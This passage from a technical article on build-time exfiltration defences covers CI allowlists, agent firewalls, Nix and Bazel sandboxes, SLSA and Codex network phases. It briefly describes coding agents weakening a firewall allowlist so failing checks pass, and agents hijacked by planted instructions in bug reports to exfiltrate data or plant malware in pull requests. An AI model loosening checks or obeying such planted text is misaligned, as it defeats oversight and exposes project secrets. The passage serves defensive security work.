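Namespace says that most allowlists are short and stable, because a typical runner needs only its source host, a package registry or two, and the services the job calls. This is probably right for simple projects, but the chance of breakage grows with the length of the list. If each destination had a 2% chance of changing in any month (an invented figure), a job with four destinations would have an 8% chance of breaking in a given month (1 − 0.98^4), and a job with 12 would have a 22% chance. At that rate, a company with dozens of complicated jobs would be repairing lists nearly every week, while the tennis club would do it about once a year.

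The bigger risk is that when the filter breaks a build, people quickly fix it by allowing a whole domain or returning the filter to audit mode, and few remember to undo the change. Coding agents can create the same problem. An agent that automatically repairs failed CI runs may read the error, find that the filter blocked a host, and add the host to the allowlist. If the allowlist is in the workflow file, this is an ordinary edit that makes the checks pass. The list should therefore be outside the repository, or a named person should have to approve every change to it.

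It makes sense to start with the jobs that hold the most valuable secrets. Release jobs usually have the strongest credentials, need few destinations and run rarely, so a strict list of allowed destinations is most useful and least disruptive there. Test jobs change more often, so a team can begin by removing their secrets and recording their traffic, then start blocking after a few weeks without unexpected connections. Recording alone uncovered the attack on tj-actions, but the first secrets were already in the build logs by then. A company with private source code has more reason to block traffic from test jobs too.

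### Default limits on GitHub's agents

GitHub already places stricter limits on some of its AI agents than on ordinary CI jobs. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, a team describes a routine task, such as sorting bug reports or investigating failed builds, in plain language, and an AI agent carries it out on a runner. The system entered public preview in June 2026 and became generally available in the autumn. By default, the agent has read-only permissions and runs in an isolated container behind a firewall, according to GitHub (2026).

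The firewall uses an allowlist, which the team sets in the same file as the task. GitHub's example allows two groups of hosts, one for basic infrastructure and one for npm packages. These groups save the team from finding each host name, but the team has to trust GitHub's choice of hosts, and a group for packages may include a service that accepts uploads.

The rest of the design covers much of this gap. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says that the system should not trust agents with secrets and should check everything they want to write. GitHub's diagram of the system shows a separate proxy holding the token that the agent needs for its AI model. The agent also can't write to GitHub directly. To post a comment or open an issue, it submits a request, and the system checks the request, removes any secrets it finds and carries it out in a separate container. An agent that has followed a stranger's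 planted instructions therefore can't simply create a repository and fill it with stolen files, as the Nx malware did.

The remaining way for data to leak is through the text the agent is allowed to publish. A program can recognise an access token fairly reliably, because tokens have a known format. It is much harder to recognise a paragraph that reveals confidential information from a private file. If an agent reads private material and posts where outsiders can see it, a person should approve its posts.

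GitHub's Copilot coding agent also has a firewall, on by default, that limits its internet access to a list GitHub recommends, mainly package registries and similar sources of software. Administrators can extend the list or turn the firewall off. When GitHub introduced the firewall in 2025, it covered commands the agent ran itself but not setup steps that a team can run beforehand, and GitHub warned that a sophisticated attack might get past it. It is therefore closer to Harden-Runner than to the planned firewall outside the machine.

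This limit applies only while the agent is working on the code. Once it opens a pull request, the project's CI builds and tests the change in a separate job, normally on a standard runner with unrestricted outbound access. If the agent had run the build script during its own session, its firewall would have blocked the request made by the tennis club's extra line. In CI, the same line could contact any server and might have access to the club's cloud key. The CI job needs a filter as well, and if the club can maintain only one, it should filter the job that has the key.

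## Building with the network switched off in Nix

Even a strict allowlist leaves a build connected to a few services, and some accept uploads. Nix, an open-source package manager for Linux and macOS, can cut the connection completely. It separates the steps that download files from the steps that turn them into a program, and only the download steps can use the network.

Nix switches off the network during builds mainly so that a build gives the same result on every machine. NixOS Wiki's *Nix (package manager)* says the sandbox is meant to remove hidden dependencies, which are things a build uses without declaring them. Protection against theft is a side benefit, which helps explain some of the default settings.

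### One small package, step by step

Suppose the tennis club uses Nix to package a small program that prints the day's bookings and needs one outside library. The club writes a recipe for each step. The download recipe gives the library's web address and the expected file's SHA-256 hash, as in the simplified example in *Advanced Attributes* from Lix, an offshoot of Nix.

Nix calls this kind of recipe a fixed-output derivation. Nix's *Advanced Attributes* explains that it has network access, unlike an ordinary recipe, because its author has declared the hash of the result in advance. Nix downloads the library, computes its hash and stops the build if it doesn't match the declared one. With 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, an attacker who takes over the server can't realistically find a second file that matches.

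Next, Nix runs the program's build script in a sandbox. According to Nix's configuration manual, the script can access only its declared inputs, a temporary build folder and a few system files. On Linux, it also runs in a private network namespace (a separate set of network connections for one group of processes), which has no internet access.

If the build script contains the agent's extra line, the line tries to contact the outside server and gets an error. It also has little to send. The club had no reason to declare its cloud key as an input, and *the build sandbox* notes that the home folder, where many tools keep their logins, doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

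As with a filter on the runner, a script that ignores the network error still passes its checks, so the malicious line may merge even though the key is safe.

### Settings to check

Nix turns on the sandbox by default only on Linux. On a Mac, the extra line would still connect to the network unless somebody had turned the sandbox on. Two other defaults also favour convenience.

| Setting | Default | Safer choice for unreviewed code |
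|---|---|---|
| `sandbox` | On for Linux, off elsewhere | On everywhere |
| `sandbox-fallback`, which builds without a sandbox if the system kernel doesn't allow one | On | Off, so that the build fails instead |
| `restrict-eval`, which limits the files and web addresses that Nix can use while it reads a recipe | Off | On |

The fallback makes sense for someone who just wants a working package, but it could leave a company unprotected on machines it assumed were protected. The third setting matters because Nix has to read a recipe before it can build anything, and a recipe can download files while Nix is reading it.

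The `sandbox` setting also has a "relaxed" mode, in which a single attribute exempts a recipe from the sandbox. A pull request could add that attribute, so a project that merges unreviewed code should avoid this mode. The settings belong on the build machine, outside the repository. The account that runs CI should not be one of Nix's "trusted users", because the manual describes that status as essentially equivalent to full administrator rights.

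### What an offline build guarantees

With the sandbox working, code in an ordinary build step can't send anything directly to the internet, and there is no list of permitted services for an attacker to exploit. If the malicious Axios release's install script had run inside such a step, it could not have fetched the trojan.

The guarantee covers only what Nix builds. A command in a workflow file normally runs on the runner itself, outside the sandbox, so Nix would not have stopped the Megalodon workflows from sending out secrets.

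Downloading steps are a further exception, because the hash controls what they bring in but doesn't limit what they send out. They can also request environment variables from the machine, an option that Nix ignores for ordinary steps. A person should therefore approve any new or changed downloading step, and secrets should be kept out of its reach. The reviewer also has to consider what the step downloads. Whoever writes the pull request also writes the hash, so a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the author chose, as with a lockfile.

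Malicious code can also pass through an offline build and act later. The malware in the Mythos 5 agent's pull request targeted developers and users, so an offline build could have packaged it without error. The program would then have run on computers with normal internet access. The same applies to a back door in the club's booking service. The sandbox can also have bugs, so teams need to install Nix's security updates promptly.

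### The same idea in Debian, Bazel and SLSA

Debian, a long-established version of Linux, has a written rule that a package's standard build commands "must not attempt network access" (current wording, quoted in Praveen, 2025, *Don't consider tests during build that can use internet if available*). The rule allows access to services that the build has started on the same machine, so a test can still use a temporary database. Some packages in Debian's non-free section are exempt.

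A rule against attempting network access is stricter than a sandbox in one way, because even a connection that fails harmlessly breaks the rule. Willis (2016) describes a debate that began when a developer noticed that a package's test tried to look up an internet address. Some developers thought the rule only needed to stop the network from affecting the result, while others saw it as a ban on leaking information. The second reading is more useful for build-time exfiltration, since even a lookup reveals some information to an outsider.

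A rule also needs enforcement. In 2023, Debian developers discussed a Java package that downloaded source code during its build (mancill, 2023, *maven-verifier depends on downloading sources at build time*). One of them tested the package with network namespaces, the Linux feature that Nix's sandbox relies on.

Bazel, a build tool from Google, also has a sandbox, but unlike Nix's, it allows network access by default. Bazel's *sandbox*, a note on an early code change, says that build steps may use the network unless their author adds a "block-network" tag. The developers chose this default because a bug in the Linux kernel caused a performance problem. Bazel's *Flag if networking is allowed or denied by default* later added a setting that lets a team block the network for every step that doesn't ask for it. A reply in Stoces (2025), *How to Stop Bazel From Accessing the Internet*, still recommends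 the tag and the setting. A team using Bazel should therefore not assume that its sandbox is offline.

Blocking the network for build steps doesn't stop Bazel itself from downloading dependencies beforehand. Blocking those downloads requires a separate control. Android's kernel project turns them off by default and has an option to allow them again.

The general name for this approach is a hermetic build. SLSA's *Requirements*, from the framework's first version, defined it as a build that declares every step, source and dependency in advance and runs without network access. That version required hermetic builds only at the highest of its four levels.

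The framework no longer requires hermetic builds. SLSA's *Build* track stops at level 3, which covers protecting the build platform from tampering. SLSA's *Future directions* page once said that hermetic builds "may or may not" be part of a future level 4, but by late November 2026 the page's working draft no longer mentioned a level 4. A project can therefore reach the top build level even if its builds have open internet access. Customers who ask a supplier for "SLSA level 3" may not realise this.

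### Codex's setup and working phases

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies a similar separation to an agent's whole session. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the cloud version as of mid-2026. A setup script installs the project's dependencies with full internet access, and then the agent starts with internet access off by default. Codex makes secrets available only to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables remain for the whole task, so the agent can read any password stored in one.

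Switching off the network protects well against an agent that a stranger has misled. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with a planted command that sends the project's latest commit message to someone else's server. In the default configuration, the command would fail.

Codex's setup phase is less secure than Nix's download steps. When Nix downloads a package, it normally only stores the file, and any code in the package runs later, offline. In a Codex setup script, the package manager may download a package and immediately run its install script, with the internet and the secrets available. A malicious release like the one of Axios in March would have had the access it needed. Codex also keeps the prepared environment for up to 12 hours and, for business customers, shares it among colleagues, so one infected setup could affect several people's tasks. A team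 should give the setup script only the secrets it needs and use the same lockfile and waiting period there as in CI.

Users can turn on internet access for the working phase, either for all sites or only for chosen ones. OpenAI offers a preset list of about 70 domains, including GitHub and npm, and an option to allow only the request methods that normally retrieve data. Anyone who uses the list should probably turn on that option too, because several of the listed services accept uploads.

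The network is also off by default on a developer's own computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs the network, and Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, confirms that the network was still off by default in November. Bolin also acknowledges that code an agent plants while offline could run later outside the sandbox, a limit that applies to Nix too. Code in a pull request may run only minutes later, when CI executes it on a connected runner.

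The cloud version has changed since mid-2026. OpenAI announced a new Codex Cloud on 30 September (VeitB, 2026, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*). It can join a company's private network through Tailscale, which warns on its blog that Codex could by default reach nearly everything on that network. An agent without internet access might therefore still read internal systems. Teams should check both internet and private network access for each environment instead of relying on the earlier defaults.

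Claude Code's cloud sessions have a comparable arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, they have setup scripts and adjustable network access, and can use certain stored credentials that are not visible inside the session.

### Why many projects build online

The most common obstacle is that many package managers and build tools download whatever is missing when they need it, often without the developer noticing. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complain that they can't build Go projects that depend on private packages. Go tries to download the packages during the task, when neither the network nor the login is available. The usual solution is to download all the dependencies during setup, but somebody has to identify them first.

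Tests cause a different problem, because some of them need the network. One Debian package disables its tests, with a comment that they need the network and would break the rule. This makes the build safer, but the tests can no longer catch ordinary bugs. Praveen asked Debian to stop treating tests that use the internet when it is available as a reason to keep a package out of a release. This seems reasonable if the only concern is whether the build works offline, but it would weaken the rule as a protection against leaks, since a malicious test would also contact a server when it could.

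Developers also have to declare every input. Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix recipes, requires a hash for each download. A lockfile already has hashes for a project's packages, but compilers, system libraries and files that a tool fetches on its own need declarations too. Each update changes a hash, and each new tool may add another hidden download. If a team finds 40 undeclared inputs and each takes half an hour to fix, the first successful offline build requires 20 hours of work, and users see no difference in the product. That effort is easier to justify for a company whose releases reach thousands of customers than for a club with one small website.

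Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* argues that disconnecting completely is impractical for many tasks, because an agent may need to fetch a repository, call a model or upload its result. Vercel has an interest in this conclusion because it sells sandboxes with adjustable network rules. But its suggestion to block access to the package registry after installation, much as in Cloudflare's example, is sensible and doesn't require Nix.

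The tennis club could do something similar in its existing CI. One step would download the packages in the lockfile with install scripts disabled, and the next would build and test the booking service in a container without a network connection. The payment test would still need a separate job with internet access. A person would also need to approve changes to the workflow file, because otherwise a pull request could reconnect the container to the network.
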